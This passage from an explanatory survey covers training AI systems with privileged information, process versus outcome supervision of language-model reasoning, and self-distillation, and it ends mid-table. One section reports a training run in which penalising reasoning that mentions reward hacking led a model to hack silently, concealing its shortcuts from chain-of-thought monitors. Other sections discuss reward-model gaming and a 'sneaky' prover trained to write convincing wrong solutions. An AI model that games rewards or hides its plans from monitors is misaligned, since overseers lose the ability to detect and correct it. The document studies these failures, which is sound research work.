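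Further training on reward often repairs a policy like this, but starting with imitation can also lead to a worse result. In another of their examples, one of four doors opens with a long, fixed code and earns 1 point. Of the other three, one earns 2 points and the others lose 2, and their positions change every time. The teacher can see which door earns 2 points and opens it. The student can't, so it learns to pick one of the three at random and loses 0.67 points on average. Reinforcement learning then has to undo this habit before the agent can find the code by chance, so skipping the imitation would have been better.

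### Sixteen tasks with cameras

A privileged teacher can be very useful in the many practical tasks that involve little deliberate information gathering. In *When Should We Prefer State-to-Visual DAgger Over Visual Reinforcement Learning?*, Mu, Li and colleagues (2024) compared two ways to train a policy that acts from camera images. In the imitation method, a teacher learned by reinforcement learning from exact positions and other state data, and a student then learned to copy it from images using DAgger. The other method used reinforcement learning directly from the images. They tested both on 16 simulated tasks from three benchmarks: eight with robot arms, five that involved balancing or moving a body, and three with a robot hand.

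Mu and colleagues called a task easy if reinforcement learning from the exact state converged within 4 million steps. Imitating a teacher did much better than direct reinforcement learning on the hard tasks, but about the same or slightly worse on the easy ones. On the easy tasks, imitation also didn't clearly need fewer steps once they counted the teacher's training. It saved computing time on most tasks, because the teacher trains without rendering images or running a vision network. The students' final performance was also more stable.

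Mu and colleagues' explanation is that direct reinforcement learning has to learn to see and act at the same time, and noisy gradients from exploration probably make the vision network harder to train. The results come from three seeds per task, and they acknowledge that their definition of difficulty isn't rigorous.

The reinforcement learning in this comparison also had privileged information, because its value function received the exact state during training, although its policy received only images. The experiment therefore compares two ways of using the same information, and the teacher worked better on hard tasks. Song and colleagues, however, describe it as a comparison with reinforcement learning without privileged information.

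### Knowing the state and forgetting the past

In their experiments, Song and colleagues compare a privileged teacher with reinforcement learning that has no privileged information. They focus on tasks where the agent can infer most, but not all, of the hidden state from what it sees.

Their theory uses the agent's belief b(s), the probability of each hidden state s given everything the agent has seen and done. The decodability error is the average chance that the most likely state is wrong:

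ε_decode = E[1 − max_s b(s)]

In the tiger problem, the probability that the student's best guess of the state is wrong is 0.5 at the start, 0.15 after one listen and 0.03 once the student has heard the tiger two more times on one side than the other. If total reward is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a student that copies the teacher according to its true belief about the state loses at most twice the sum of these error probabilities over all steps. Imitation is therefore safe if the student nearly always knows the state.

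Reinforcement learning depends on something else. In practice, an agent often receives only its last L observations, as a stack of video frames. The belief contraction error measures how much it loses by forgetting everything earlier:

ε_contract = E[Σ_s |b(s) − b_L(s)|]

Here b_L is the belief based on the last L observations and the actions between them. If this error is small, the stack is nearly as good as the full history, and reinforcement learning can find the action that earns the most on average for each stack without having to identify the state.

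To compare the two errors, Song and colleagues use a model called the perturbed Block MDP. Each observation normally identifies the hidden state, but with probability δ it comes from an arbitrary distribution and may be misleading. If there are S possible states, they prove that

ε_contract ≤ 2√S · (8δ)^(L/2)

With 100 states and a δ of 1 percent, the bound is 0.13 for four frames and 0.0008 for eight, no matter how random the environment is. But more frames mean more possible stacks to learn about, and the proven upper bound on the time reinforcement learning needs grows exponentially with L.

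The decodability error depends heavily on how random the environment is. In a deterministic environment, every observation adds evidence about the same unknown starting state, so the error shrinks quickly over time. Imitation then loses only an amount proportional to δ, plus a term for limited memory that falls as L increases. In a random environment, the hidden state keeps changing in ways the student can't predict. Song and colleagues' worst case draws a new state at every step, which makes earlier observations useless. If the student misreads 1 percent of the states, it has a 63 percent chance of departing from the teacher's actions at least once in 100 steps, however long its memory.

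This result is limited because it measures the student's distance from the teacher instead of from the best possible student. A reinforcement learning agent with the same sensor would misread the state just as often. It can do better only by choosing actions that make mistakes less frequent or less harmful, and how much this helps depends on the task.

Access to the hidden state during training also has a provable benefit. Song and colleagues cite earlier work on environments where the last L observations and actions always determine the state. With A possible actions, learning without privileged information can take on the order of Aᴸ samples, which is 100 million for ten actions and eight steps. With access to the hidden state, the number of samples need not grow exponentially with L.

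### Walkers, dogs and humanoids with noisy motors

Song and colleagues tested the theory by training a simulated two-legged walker to run and a simulated dog and humanoid to walk. The students saw stacks of images, usually three at a time. In the standard simulator, which is deterministic, DAgger reached the best final performance on all three tasks and converged faster than reinforcement learning, even counting the teacher's training time. Plain imitation was competitive on the walker but did worse on the dog and the humanoid.

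They then added random noise to the motor commands, with a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. Reinforcement learning generally did better relative to DAgger as the noise increased, and it outperformed DAgger at the higher levels. Longer stacks of frames sometimes improved reinforcement learning, which then needed more computing time, but they did not improve DAgger.

These results fit the theory, but the evidence for the mechanism is weaker. Song and colleagues estimated belief contraction by comparing predictions from a few frames with predictions from ten. The dog had the largest estimated error of the three bodies, yet it was also the body on which reinforcement learning came closest to the best performance.

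### A teacher with unsteady legs

A teacher trained with more motor noise than the student will face can produce a better student than one trained with the same noise. Song and colleagues trained five teachers with noise levels from 0.1 to 0.5, and students copied them in an environment with a level of 0.2. Some of the teachers trained above 0.2 produced better students than the teacher trained at 0.2, by a large margin for the humanoid and a modest one for the dog. When the student's environment had no noise, the extra noise in the teacher's training no longer helped.

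A student doesn't need to know the exact state if the teacher would act similarly in every likely state. Suppose a robot can't tell two positions apart. In the first, it can safely put its foot anywhere from 0 to 10 centimetres ahead, and in the second, anywhere from 4 to 14. A teacher with perfect motors might choose 0 in the first and 5 in the second. A student that minimises squared error learns the average, 2.5, which fails in the second position.

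If the teacher's foot can land up to 4 centimetres off target, the teacher must aim for 4 to 6 centimetres in the first position and 8 to 10 in the second. The average is then between 6 and 8, which is safe in both. The wider safety margins of the LEAD driving expert make it easier to copy for a similar reason. But if errors can exceed 5 centimetres, no target is completely safe, and the teacher's choices could become harder to copy again.

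Song and colleagues measure this effect with an action-prediction error, which replaces the probability of the most likely state with the probability of the teacher's most likely action. Their bound on the student's loss still holds with this substitution. In the experiments, teachers with a lower action-prediction error generally produced better students.

### Privileged information for the critic only

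Developers can also use privileged information without a teacher. Actor-critic methods train a policy, the actor, with the help of a value function, the critic. After each action, the critic's estimates V give an error

δ = r + γV(next situation) − V(current situation)

where r is the reward, γ is again the discount, and δ now stands for this error. A positive δ means that things went better than the critic predicted, so training makes the action more likely. The finished agent doesn't use the critic, which can therefore see anything the simulator knows.

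*Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) gave the full state to the critic and only camera images to the actor. The critic can then estimate values without first learning to interpret images.

Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, found a flaw in this design. A critic that sees only the state is given the tiger's location but not whether the agent has listened. Suppose an agent nearly always opens a door at random, but occasionally listens once and then opens the door that sounds safe. Its average score is about −45 if it opens a door immediately and −6.5 if it has listened, not counting the penalty for listening. Without discounting, the average errors are as follows.

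| Action | Critic sees the state | Critic sees the state and the history |
|---|---|---|
| Open a door immediately | 0 | 0 |
| Listen | −1 | +37.5 |
| Open the safe-sounding door after listening | +38.5 | 0 |

The state-only critic credits only the opening of the door, not the listening that made the choice possible. Training then makes the agent listen less, although listening is worth 37.5 points.

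More generally, Baisero and Amato show that the value of a state alone isn't well defined for an agent with memory. That value depends on which histories could have led to the state, and there is no fixed distribution over histories of every possible length. They correct this by giving the critic both the history and the state. The critic's average value over the states that fit a history equals the value of that history, so the policy gradient is correct on average.

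Baisero and Amato tested the correction on eight navigation tasks with 20 runs per method. The state-only critic was competitive on just one. The corrected critic matched or beat both the state-only critic and an ordinary critic that sees only the history. Only the corrected critic solved two tasks, similar to the tiger problem, in which the agent must visit a priest to learn which way leads to heaven and which to hell. They point out that Pinto and colleagues' cameras showed almost the entire workspace, so their robot had little hidden information to look for and the flaw did no harm.

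The policy gradient needs only the value of the history, so it isn't obvious why giving the corrected critic the true state should help. Baisero and Amato suggest that the state works as a ready-made feature, so the critic doesn't have to learn a useful summary of a long history. They conjecture that a state drawn at random from the agent's belief would work as well. If so, the state helps by making the critic's learning problem easier, and it doesn't need to be the true one.

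### Errors that more training can't remove

*A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) offers another explanation. Real agents don't remember their full history, so they may treat different histories as the same, a problem called aliasing. An agent that remembers only the last sound can't distinguish "left, left" from "right, left", although the tiger's position is 97 percent certain in the first case and only 50 percent certain in the second.

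For an ordinary critic that sees only the agent's memory, they bound the average error by

ε_td + ε_app + ε_shift + ε_alias

The terms come from the limited number of training updates, the limited form of the value function, a mismatch between the situations used in training, and aliasing. A critic that also sees the state has the same kind of bound without ε_alias. Halving the training term takes 16 times as many updates. The aliasing term doesn't depend on the number of updates, so more training can't remove it.

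The advantage isn't guaranteed. If the agent's memory already contains everything relevant, ε_alias is zero for both critics. Lambrechts and colleagues note that another error can grow, because the actor has to learn from values that depend on a state it can't see. Their analysis assumes linear value functions and a fixed memory, but most practical agents use deep networks that learn what to remember. *Reinformed Dreamer* (2026) notes that the use of privileged information still lacks a detailed theoretical justification in world models, which learn to predict how an environment will change.

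### More state isn't always better

A critic doesn't need the full state. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) proves that the policy gradient stays correct on average if the critic sees the history plus any signal that depends on the state. The choice of signal affects only how well the critic learns.

Across 12 tasks, critics with selected signals often matched or beat critics with the full state. In the memory game Concentration, the full state seemed to hinder learning, probably because it contained so many irrelevant details. The full state was slightly better on one of the heaven-and-hell tasks, and an ordinary critic did best on a task that requires remembering the first item in a sequence. For six of the tasks, Ebi and colleagues show only the best version of their method, which biases the comparison in its favour.

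They also tested ways to choose a signal. One, which can be applied before training, predicts the signal and the future reward from the agent's history and action, then checks whether the two prediction errors are related. If they are, the signal probably contains something useful that the history doesn't. Another checks after training whether the signal made the critic's predictions more accurate. Like the potential of privileged information in classification, both measure how useful the information is while it is available.

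In one artificial environment, the state had five features and almost all of the reward depended on the last two, but the agent saw only the first two. The table gives the area under the learning curve for different critics.

| Features added to the critic | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| None | 106,000 |
| The irrelevant third feature | 108,000 |
| The two that determine the reward | 123,000 |
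| All three | 119,000 |

The standard deviation between runs was 16,000 to 18,000, so the difference between the last two rows could easily be due to chance. The experiment supports choosing relevant variables more strongly than it supports leaving out irrelevant ones.

### Combining imitation and reward

A privileged critic leaves the actor to learn from images by reinforcement learning, which is the slow part that a teacher avoids. Hybrid methods try to keep the teacher for the situations where it helps. Weihs and colleagues' method, ADVISOR, uses the loss

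w · (imitation loss) + (1 − w) · (reinforcement learning loss)

and sets w separately for each situation. An extra policy, which has the same observations as the student, learns only by imitation. If it can reproduce the teacher's action with confidence, w is close to 1. If it can't, the action probably depends on hidden information, so w is close to 0 and the student learns from reward. In the corridor, the student would learn by trial and error until it sees an end, and from the teacher after that.

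The weight depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The divergence is 0.69 if the extra policy gives the teacher's action a probability of 50 percent, and 0.01 if it gives 99 percent. The cosine rule for auxiliary losses also switches a teacher off when its advice seems harmful, but it does so based on noisy gradients rather than on whether the student could have known what to do.

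Weihs and colleagues report that ADVISOR outperformed pure imitation, pure reinforcement learning and simpler combinations of the two on 13 tasks, from grid worlds to realistic 3D homes. They also found that students learned better policies from teachers whose view of the environment was closer to their own.

Warrington and colleagues (2021) instead train the teacher together with the student, so that imitating it leads to the best policy possible with the student's observations. In the tiger problem, such a teacher would have to demonstrate listening. Weihs and colleagues point out that a fixed teacher, such as a shortest-path program, can't be trained this way. Song and colleagues list several more recent hybrids, including *TGRL* (2023) and *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025), but note that most such methods still need reinforcement learning on complex observations.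 Training a teacher with extra motor noise is much simpler, but Song and colleagues haven't tested it on tasks that require active information gathering.

A teacher can help even a student that never imitates it. Ebi and colleagues point out that the teacher's preferred action depends on the state, so it is a valid signal for the critic. In the tiger problem, that action would show the critic which door is safe, while the actor could still discover that listening is worthwhile.

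## Supervising the written reasoning of language models

A language model that works through a maths problem in writing may take dozens of steps before it earns a reward. These steps are known as a chain of thought, and only the last one gives an answer to check. Outcome supervision labels that answer as right or wrong. Process supervision labels every step, so the intermediate variable is whether the reasoning is correct so far. If a ten-step solution ends in a wrong answer, step labels show where the first mistake occurred, which the outcome label can't do.

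Developers usually use the labels to train a reward model, a second language model that scores solutions. An outcome reward model predicts whether the final answer is right, and a process reward model predicts whether each step is right. In best-of-N selection, the first model writes N solutions and the reward model picks one. In reinforcement learning, developers use the scores to train the first model to write higher-scoring solutions.

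### Similar answers, sounder reasoning

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. All the models started from the same 70-billion-parameter language model. The most outcome-based version was given five worked examples, then trained on those of its own solutions that reached the right answer. The process-based versions were trained to imitate solutions written by people. For the process reward model, annotators also marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 model-written solutions, which gave 9,856 step labels.

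They measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a correct answer came from reasoning with at least one wrong step. One problem asked how many face masks someone uses in two days if they change masks twice per outing and go out three times a day. A model correctly found six masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and reached the correct answer, 12. The table shows both error rates. Each model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model selected the final answer.

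| Trained on | Choice of solution | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Process supervision hardly improved the answers but made the reasoning behind them much sounder. The figures for wrong steps are noisy, though. The 19.8 percent would be 7.9 percent if both annotators had to object, and 31.7 percent if one objection were enough. The labels also differ greatly in length, since a final answer takes one to four tokens (words or pieces of words) and a full solution takes hundreds.

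The outcome reward model did surprisingly well in the last column. Although it was trained only on final answers, its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85 percent of the time and with the final-answer labels only 77 percent. The readable variable thus emerged without step labels. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for the model than working out the answer internally. When they used reinforcement learning to improve the model that had imitated human solutions, it gave wrong answers 12.7 percent of the time with rewards from the outcome reward model and 12.9 percent with rewards from the process reward model.

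They warn that this may be specific to maths, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. An assistant rated on user satisfaction could raise its score by manipulating the user, and the outcome label would then reward a bad process.

### The claim of a negative alignment tax

Six months later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, found a larger advantage for step labels. The team used MATH, a much harder set of competition problems, and collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. Labellers rated each step positive, negative or neutral. To make better use of the labellers' time, the team mostly showed them solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that had the wrong answer.

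The process reward model scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct, so a single doubtful step can greatly lower the score. Ten steps at 98 percent give a score of 0.82. If one of them drops to 30 percent, the score falls to 0.25.

The process reward model picked a solution with the right answer 78.2 percent of the time when choosing from 1,860 solutions per problem, compared with 72.4 percent for the outcome reward model and 69.6 percent for majority voting. Lightman and colleagues concluded that process supervision has a negative alignment tax, at least in maths, because it rewards reasoning that people endorse and also performs better. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* adds that nobody knew how far the results would generalise beyond maths.

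The headline comparison isn't matched. The outcome reward model trained on a larger set of randomly sampled solutions, and the process reward model on a smaller set rich in convincing mistakes. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with small reward models. Their large process reward model stood in for the human labellers, and the small models trained on identical solutions with one of three kinds of label:

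- a label for each step, from the large model
- one label for the whole solution, positive only if the large model accepted every step
- one label for the whole solution, based on whether the final answer was right

Step labels gave the best results at every amount of data, but it is debatable which of the other two methods is the fair baseline. Outcome supervision normally means checking the final answer, though this also rewards solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. Having the large model judge the whole solution avoids this problem, but that model was trained on step labels, so the baseline already benefits from step supervision. It is still the more useful comparison for credit assignment, because both small models learn from the same judge and only one is trained on where the mistake is.

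This result supports a negative performance tax for choosing among solutions. It doesn't show that step labels produce a better reasoner, because the model that wrote the solutions never trained on those labels. It also leaves out the cost of labeling. A program can check a final answer for almost nothing, but a person has to read a solution line by line to find the first error. In the terms of Leike's essay, the performance tax was negative and the development expense was large. The forum post that argued for negative alignment taxes cited this kind of step-by-step reward as an example but didn't mention the development expense.

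### How many more examples do final answers need?

Step labels seem bound to reduce the number of examples a learner needs, because they carry more information. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that in reinforcement learning the saving is limited. Suppose each of H steps earns some reward but the data show only the total, R. Their method looks for step rewards r that add up to the observed totals:

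minimise Σ (r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_H, a_H) − R)²

Here s is the situation at each step and a is the action. The method then passes these estimated rewards to any algorithm that requires a reward for every step. With n recorded attempts and M candidate reward functions, the error in the estimated value of a policy is at most of order

H^(3/2) · √(C · log(M/δ) / n)

where δ is the probability that the bound fails and C measures how well the data cover what the policy does.

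When the estimated totals fit across many attempts, the partial sums must be nearly right too. This is surprising, because an estimate could be 0.3 too high on one step and 0.3 too low on another and still give the right total. But different attempts pass through the same situation with different beginnings and endings. What happens after that situation doesn't depend on how the agent got there, so errors before it can't reliably cancel errors after it.

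Outcome supervision is then no harder than process supervision up to polynomial factors in H, but those factors can still be large. The bound implies that the data needed grow like H³, and H³ is 8,000 for 20 steps.

The coverage assumption is more restrictive. C is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes some action in some situation and how often that combination appears in the recorded data. For example, a task might have 20 successive choices between two options, with the recorded choices made at random and the new policy always taking the first option. If the situation is only the number of the current step, C is 2. If it includes all the earlier choices, the new policy's full path appears in the data on average only once in 2²⁰ attempts, so C is about a million.

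Text belongs to the second case because a language model's situation is everything it has written so far. Jia and colleagues note this when applying their result to a method that trains language models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Guarantees for learning from step rewards also depend on C, so the two kinds of supervision remain comparable, but when C is a million, we can learn little about practical training from either guarantee.

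The theorem is also about the number of examples needed, not the amount of computation. Parity can be learned from few examples, but gradient descent fails to learn it without step labels, so the theorem is compatible with the large savings proved for composed tasks. Jia and colleagues attribute any practical gap between the two kinds of supervision to the algorithms. The theorem concerns only the total reward, which is just as high for the solution with two days in a day as for a sound one.

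### Step labels made from final answers

Developers can also produce step labels without annotators. They take a partial solution, have a model finish it many times, and count how often the answer is correct. If the success rate is 40 percent before a step and 70 percent after it, the step has an advantage of 0.3. Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding advantages leads to the same best policy as rewarding the outcome, but that rewarding success rates can lead to a worse one.

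Suppose a model succeeds 60 percent of the time after opening A, whatever it writes next. After opening B it succeeds only 10 percent of the time, because it usually picks the wrong second step, though the right one guarantees success. If the reward is the sum of the success rates after each step, A gets 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 and the perfect route through B gets only 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1, so training favours A. If the reward is instead the sum of the advantages, which are the changes in success rate at each step, A gets 0.6 − v and the perfect route through B gets (0.1 − v) + 0.9 = 1 − v, where v is the success rate at the start. Training then correctly favours the route through B.

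Labels like these measure whether a step is useful, which is not quite what a human annotator judges. A false statement hardly lowers a step's score if the model nearly always recovers from it.

### Why DeepSeek-R1 dropped step-level rewards

DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model that the company DeepSeek released in January 2025, learned mainly by reinforcement learning on results that a program can check, such as numerical answers or code that has to pass tests. In the accompanying paper, Guo and colleagues list process reward models among their unsuccessful attempts and give three reasons. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic labels weren't good enough and human labels don't scale. Third, a model trained against a learned reward model finds ways to score well without reasoning well, and retraining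 the reward model to prevent this takes more computation and complicates training.

All of this is consistent with Lightman and colleagues, because Guo and colleagues agree that process reward models are good at choosing among finished solutions. They argue that the benefit is small compared with the added computation in large-scale reinforcement learning, where the model being trained also keeps adapting to the reward model.

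In 2025, rewarding checkable results became the usual way to train reasoning models. Proofs are an exception because they have no final number to compare, so for *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), DeepSeek trained a model to grade the rigour of proofs and used its grades as a reward. This again supervises the reasoning, but with a grade for the whole proof instead of a label for each step. Leading developers disclose few details about the rewards used to train their 2026 models, so it is hard to say how much step-level supervision they use.

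An early version of DeepSeek-R1 mixed languages in its reasoning, so the developers added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. Guo and colleagues report that this made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

### What a checkable solution costs

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, measured a larger trade-off. They call a solution legible if a reader can check it and notice any mistake. When they trained a model from the GPT-4 family only to get grade-school maths answers right, its accuracy rose, but people with limited time found its solutions harder to evaluate.

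Their alternative needs no step labels. It repeats two stages:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. A larger model, the prover, trains in two roles. In the helpful role it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for incorrect ones that do.

The next verifier learns what to watch for from the sneaky solutions. As training progressed, people became more accurate at checking the helpful solutions and less accurate at checking the sneaky ones, so solutions that were legible to a small model were also legible to humans.

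The helpful prover ended up more accurate than at the start but less accurate than the model trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this difference a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the accuracies as 60 percent for the prover and 80 percent for the model trained for correctness alone.

The tax can arise even if a correct solution always earns more than an incorrect one. Suppose a correct solution earns 2 points if it is convincing and 1 if it isn't, and a wrong one earns nothing. A terse style that is right 80 percent of the time but never convincing averages 0.8 points. A careful style that is right 60 percent of the time and always convincing averages 1.2, so training pushes the model toward the less accurate style.

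Kim and Lee separate correctness from checkability. They train a solver only to get right answers, and a second model, the translator, rewrites each solution in a checkable form while keeping its answer. They tested this on grade-school problems with Llama 2, a small model from 2023.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Trained for correctness only | 57.0% |
| Trained to be correct and checkable at once | 22.3% |
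| Solver with a separate translator | 56.9% |

The translator removed the loss of accuracy, but every problem now requires two texts. By Leike's measure, which counts extra computation, the tax could approach 100 percent, though the translations became shorter during training. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check, so the last row shows that accuracy was maintained, but the gain in legibility remains uncertain.

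They also suggest another cause of the original tax. The prover had no room to reason before writing its proof, so it had to work out the answer and present it in the same text. If that is the main cause, the tax might be much smaller for a model with a private scratchpad. The translated proof would then help people check the answer, but it would not show them how the model found it.

### Penalising what the reasoning reveals

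People who monitor AI systems want to see a model's reasoning, because a model that plans to cheat on a task often writes the plan in its chain of thought. Monitoring the chain of thought can catch this only while the model keeps writing such plans down.

Training can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable record of what it does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking (taking a shortcut that earns the reward without doing the task as intended) was accidentally applied to the written reasoning. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent over the run, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26 percent more frequent. The share of hacks that the model carried out without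 mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

These figures imply that the model added more silent hacks than it dropped open ones. For every 100 hacks at the start, about 11 were silent and 89 open. If the signs of hacking are a fair count of hacks, there were 126 at the end, about 46 silent and 80 open, so silent hacking roughly quadrupled while open hacking fell by about a tenth. The 61 percent drop was in vocabulary, and anyone who had used it to judge the penalty would have thought the penalty was working.

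In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This control makes the penalty the likely cause of the change in wording, but the evidence is a single pair of small runs.

A simple example reproduces the incentive. Suppose an honest attempt passes the tests 40 percent of the time and a hack passes 90 percent of the time. With a reward of 1 for passing and a penalty of 0.6 for mentioning a hack, an honest attempt earns 0.4 on average, an open hack 0.3 and a silent hack 0.9. The penalty makes an honest attempt more rewarding than an open hack, as its designers would want, but a silent hack still earns the most.

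Similar accidents have happened at Anthropic, according to the critical post *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. But the harm isn't inevitable, and *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* notes that earlier studies disagree about when reinforcement learning makes written reasoning less useful to a monitor.

Process supervision and the accidental penalty score different things in the written reasoning. When an annotator compares a step with the problem and marks "there are 2 days in a day" as wrong, the model can improve its score by reasoning correctly. A penalty on "I'll hard-code the expected output" punishes a true statement of what the model is about to do, so the model can avoid the penalty by leaving out the sentence and still hard-coding the output.

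The difference also depends on how developers use the score. Lightman and colleagues' reward model only chose among finished solutions, so it did not change the model that wrote them. When step scores are used as a reward in reinforcement learning, the model can learn to write steps that look correct to the grader while reaching its answer another way. Uesato and colleagues caution that most of a language model's reasoning takes place in its internal activations, and the written steps need not represent it. Training on step labels can therefore make the written argument valid even if the model does not use that argument to reach its answer.

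## Language models taught by a copy that sees the solution

Step labels are expensive, but many maths datasets already include worked solutions. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) turns these solutions into a training signal for every token. Its method, on-policy self-distillation, uses one language model in two roles. The student is given only the problem and writes an attempt. The teacher, a frozen copy of the same model, is also given the worked solution. At each position in the student's attempt, the teacher computes probabilities for the next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. The method applies generalized distillation to situations the student itself reached, as in DAgger.

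### The loss at a single token

For a candidate token v at one position, let S(v) be the student's probability, given the problem and the attempt so far. Let T(v) be the teacher's probability, given the same text and the solution. For an attempt of N tokens,

loss = (1/N) Σ_positions Σ_v min{ T(v) · log(T(v)/S(v)), τ }

Without the cap τ, the inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between teacher and student.

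In one of the paper's sample problems, the student must find the derivative of 3x² + 2x − 5 at x = 2. Suppose it has correctly written "6x" and is about to choose the next token.

| Next token | Student | Teacher | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | 60% | 90% | 0.365 |
| − | 30% | 5% | −0.090 |
| Anything else | 10% | 5% | −0.035 |

The contributions add up to 0.24. Gradient descent on this sum raises the student's score for the plus sign in proportion to 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and lowers its score for the minus sign in proportion to 0.25. The student gets this correction even if the attempt later goes wrong.

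Zhao and colleagues added the cap because connecting words produced larger differences than numbers and operators did, and they dominated the training. In their smallest model, the cap prevented a collapse in accuracy. But a term at the cap is constant, so it has no gradient. With a common setting of τ = 0.05, the plus sign's term has no effect, and the other two terms slightly lower the plus sign's probability. Taken literally, the formula trains the model toward the teacher's small corrections but can push it away from the large ones.

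### Gains in maths and in agents

Zhao and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open-weight models, and tested them on three maths competitions with 30 problems each. They compared the method with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several attempts at a problem and favours those with the right answer. The table shows average accuracy.

| Model | Before training | GRPO, best checkpoints | Self-distillation, best checkpoints | Self-distillation, after 100 steps |
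|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 37.1% | 37.7% | 43.4% | 42.5% |
| 4 billion | 61.2% | 62.7% | 63.6% | 61.4% |
| 8 billion | 61.8% | 64.0% | 64.8% | 63.4% |

Choosing the best checkpoint on the test problems flatters both methods. Only the smallest model has a clear advantage over GRPO.

The saving in computation is easier to see. Self-distillation used one attempt of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight of up to 16,000 each. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports that on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 50 steps of self-distillation took 0.66 GPU-hours, while GRPO took 114. Accuracy rose from 34.0 percent to a similar level with both methods, 38.0 with self-distillation and 37.1 with GRPO. On the 8-billion-parameter model, self-distillation still used less than a hundredth of the computation,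 but it lowered accuracy from 64.1 to 60.8 percent.

For agents that carry out tasks with software tools, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, combined the same idea with a reward. They wanted to learn from leading models whose developers hide the written reasoning but show the actions. Their teacher copy sees the tool calls from a successful run, and the student maximises

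reward − β · KL(student ‖ teacher)

where β sets the weight of the divergence. In another version, they trained teacher and student together, so the teacher learned to use the tool calls without straying too far from what the student would do. On simulated customer service and travel planning, this joint version outperformed imitation followed by reinforcement learning, even when the imitation stage had access to the full reasoning. The simpler version did so only in some cases. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared 16 kinds of privileged information on three agent benchmarks. Combining the most effective kind with GRPO gave better results than a matched run of GRPO alone. Privileged information may be more valuable here than in maths because, as Penaloza and colleagues point out, weaker models seldom complete such tasks by themselves.

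### Training without the solution

In the maths experiments, the teacher and student differ in a second way. Qwen3 can answer directly or in a thinking mode, where it first writes a long chain of thought. In Zhao and colleagues' method, the student writes its training attempts in direct mode, the teacher scores them in thinking mode, and the final test uses thinking mode. The student could therefore learn something from the teacher even if the teacher didn't see the solution.

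In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (September 2026) separated the two differences. They prepared 5,319 problems with six versions of each solution, from the bare answer to a full reasoning trace, and also trained students whose teacher saw no solution. The table shows how many percentage points Qwen3-1.7B gained in thinking mode.

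| What the teacher sees | Average length in tokens | Similar problems, step 100 | Competition problems, step 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No solution | 0 | +1.8 | +4.1 |
| Another problem's answer | 13 | +1.7 | +4.1 |
| The correct answer | 13 | +2.4 | +3.7 |
| A polished solution | 526 | +3.1 | +4.9 |
| A full reasoning trace | 4,916 | +2.4 | +2.3 |

Training without a solution produced most of the gain, and even a wrong answer did no harm. On similar problems, the polished solution added 1.3 points over solution-free training, with a 95 percent interval from 0.2 to 2.4. But this was one of six comparisons, and six independent comparisons would produce at least one such result by chance about a quarter of the time. After correcting for this, the advantage was no longer statistically significant.

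The evidence for a benefit is stronger in SmolLM3-3B, a model from another family, where the full trace added 2 points over training without a solution at step 50. By step 100, all the SmolLM3 students were worse than before training, though the full trace limited the decline. The ranking also depends on the test, since in direct mode at step 50, the student trained with the full trace scored 10.6 points lower than the one trained without a solution.

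When Zhang and colleagues had the students write their training attempts in thinking mode, the gains became declines in both model families. The attempts also became much longer, and the training loss covered only their first 1,024 tokens. Extending the loss to 4,096 tokens, or spreading it over the attempt, made no clear difference at the same checkpoint.

In October, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) varied the teacher's mode and its solution independently in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*. The student always wrote in direct mode. The table gives Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on the three competitions at the best checkpoint, over four seeds.

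| Teacher's mode | Solution shown | Tested in direct mode | Tested in thinking mode |
|---|---|---|---|
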